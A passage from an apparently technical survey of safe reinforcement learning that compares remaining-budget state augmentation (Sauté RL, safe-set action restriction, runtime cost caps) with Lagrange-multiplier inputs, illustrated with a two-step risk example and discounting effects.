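*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) uses the budget to rule out actions, so the designer doesn't have to choose a penalty. It does this in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded runs. The method sets an initial budget for each starting state and updates it with the same division by γ as in Sauté RL. It then allows only actions that keep the agent in a set of safe states, which depends on the remaining budget.

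A vehicle that can no longer stop in time is outside the safe set if its remaining budget is less than the cost of a crash. The budget is still positive, so a rule that applies only once the budget runs out would take effect too late. The difficulty is then learning the safe set accurately, because an error can allow a dangerous action or rule out a useful one.

*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead corrects a trained policy while it is in use. At each step, the method computes a cap on immediate cost from the remaining budget, the number of steps left and the context. If the policy's action would cost more than the cap, the method replaces it with one that wouldn't. As long as the cap never exceeds the remaining budget and an action within the cap is always available, every run stays within its budget.

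A simple version would set the cap at each step by dividing the remaining budget by the number of steps left. In the two-step example, the cap is 0.5 at step one and 1 at step two, so the agent waits, which is optimal. But if the first risk had a reward of 4 instead of 2, the agent should take it, and the cap would still forbid it. A rule based only on cost can keep every run within the limit, but because it ignores reward, it can also forbid early risks that are worth taking.

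### Budget or multiplier as the input?

Policies that receive a multiplier also have a record of past cost. Sootla and colleagues argue that tracking the cost directly makes the multiplier unnecessary, which is true for a limit on the total cost of a run. But the multiplier and the tracked cost contain different information and suit different limits.

| | Multiplier | Remaining budget |
|---|---|---|
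| What it records | Past shortfall against a long-run average | What this run may still spend |
| When a new run begins | Keeps its value | Returns to d |
| Price of cost | The multiplier itself | The future reward lost by spending |
| What the limit covers | The average over a long time | The total cost of each run |

Suppose the agent does the two-step job many times. If it receives the multiplier λ as input, it takes the first risk whenever λ is below 2 and declines it whenever λ is above 2. When λ changes in small steps, the agent earns close to 3.5 per run in the long term at an average cost of 1, but about a quarter of its runs still have a cost of 2. If it instead has a budget that returns to 1 before each run, the cost of a run never exceeds 1, but the agent earns 3 per run, about half a unit less.

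A budget is harder to apply to a task that never ends. The monitoring robot described earlier has an average cost of 2/3 per step for its time outside room 1, even when it meets its limits, so without discounting it would use up a budget of 100 in 150 steps. Discounting lets a budget last forever, but it also makes unspent budget grow. With γ = 0.99, a budget of 10 becomes 27 after 100 steps without cost, so an agent that has been safe for a while may cause much more harm later.

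Methods that track cost directly can still enforce different limits. The method of Yu, Bae and Lee records cost in much the same way as Sauté RL, but its capped penalty limits only the long-run average, whereas an infinite penalty limits the cost of every run.
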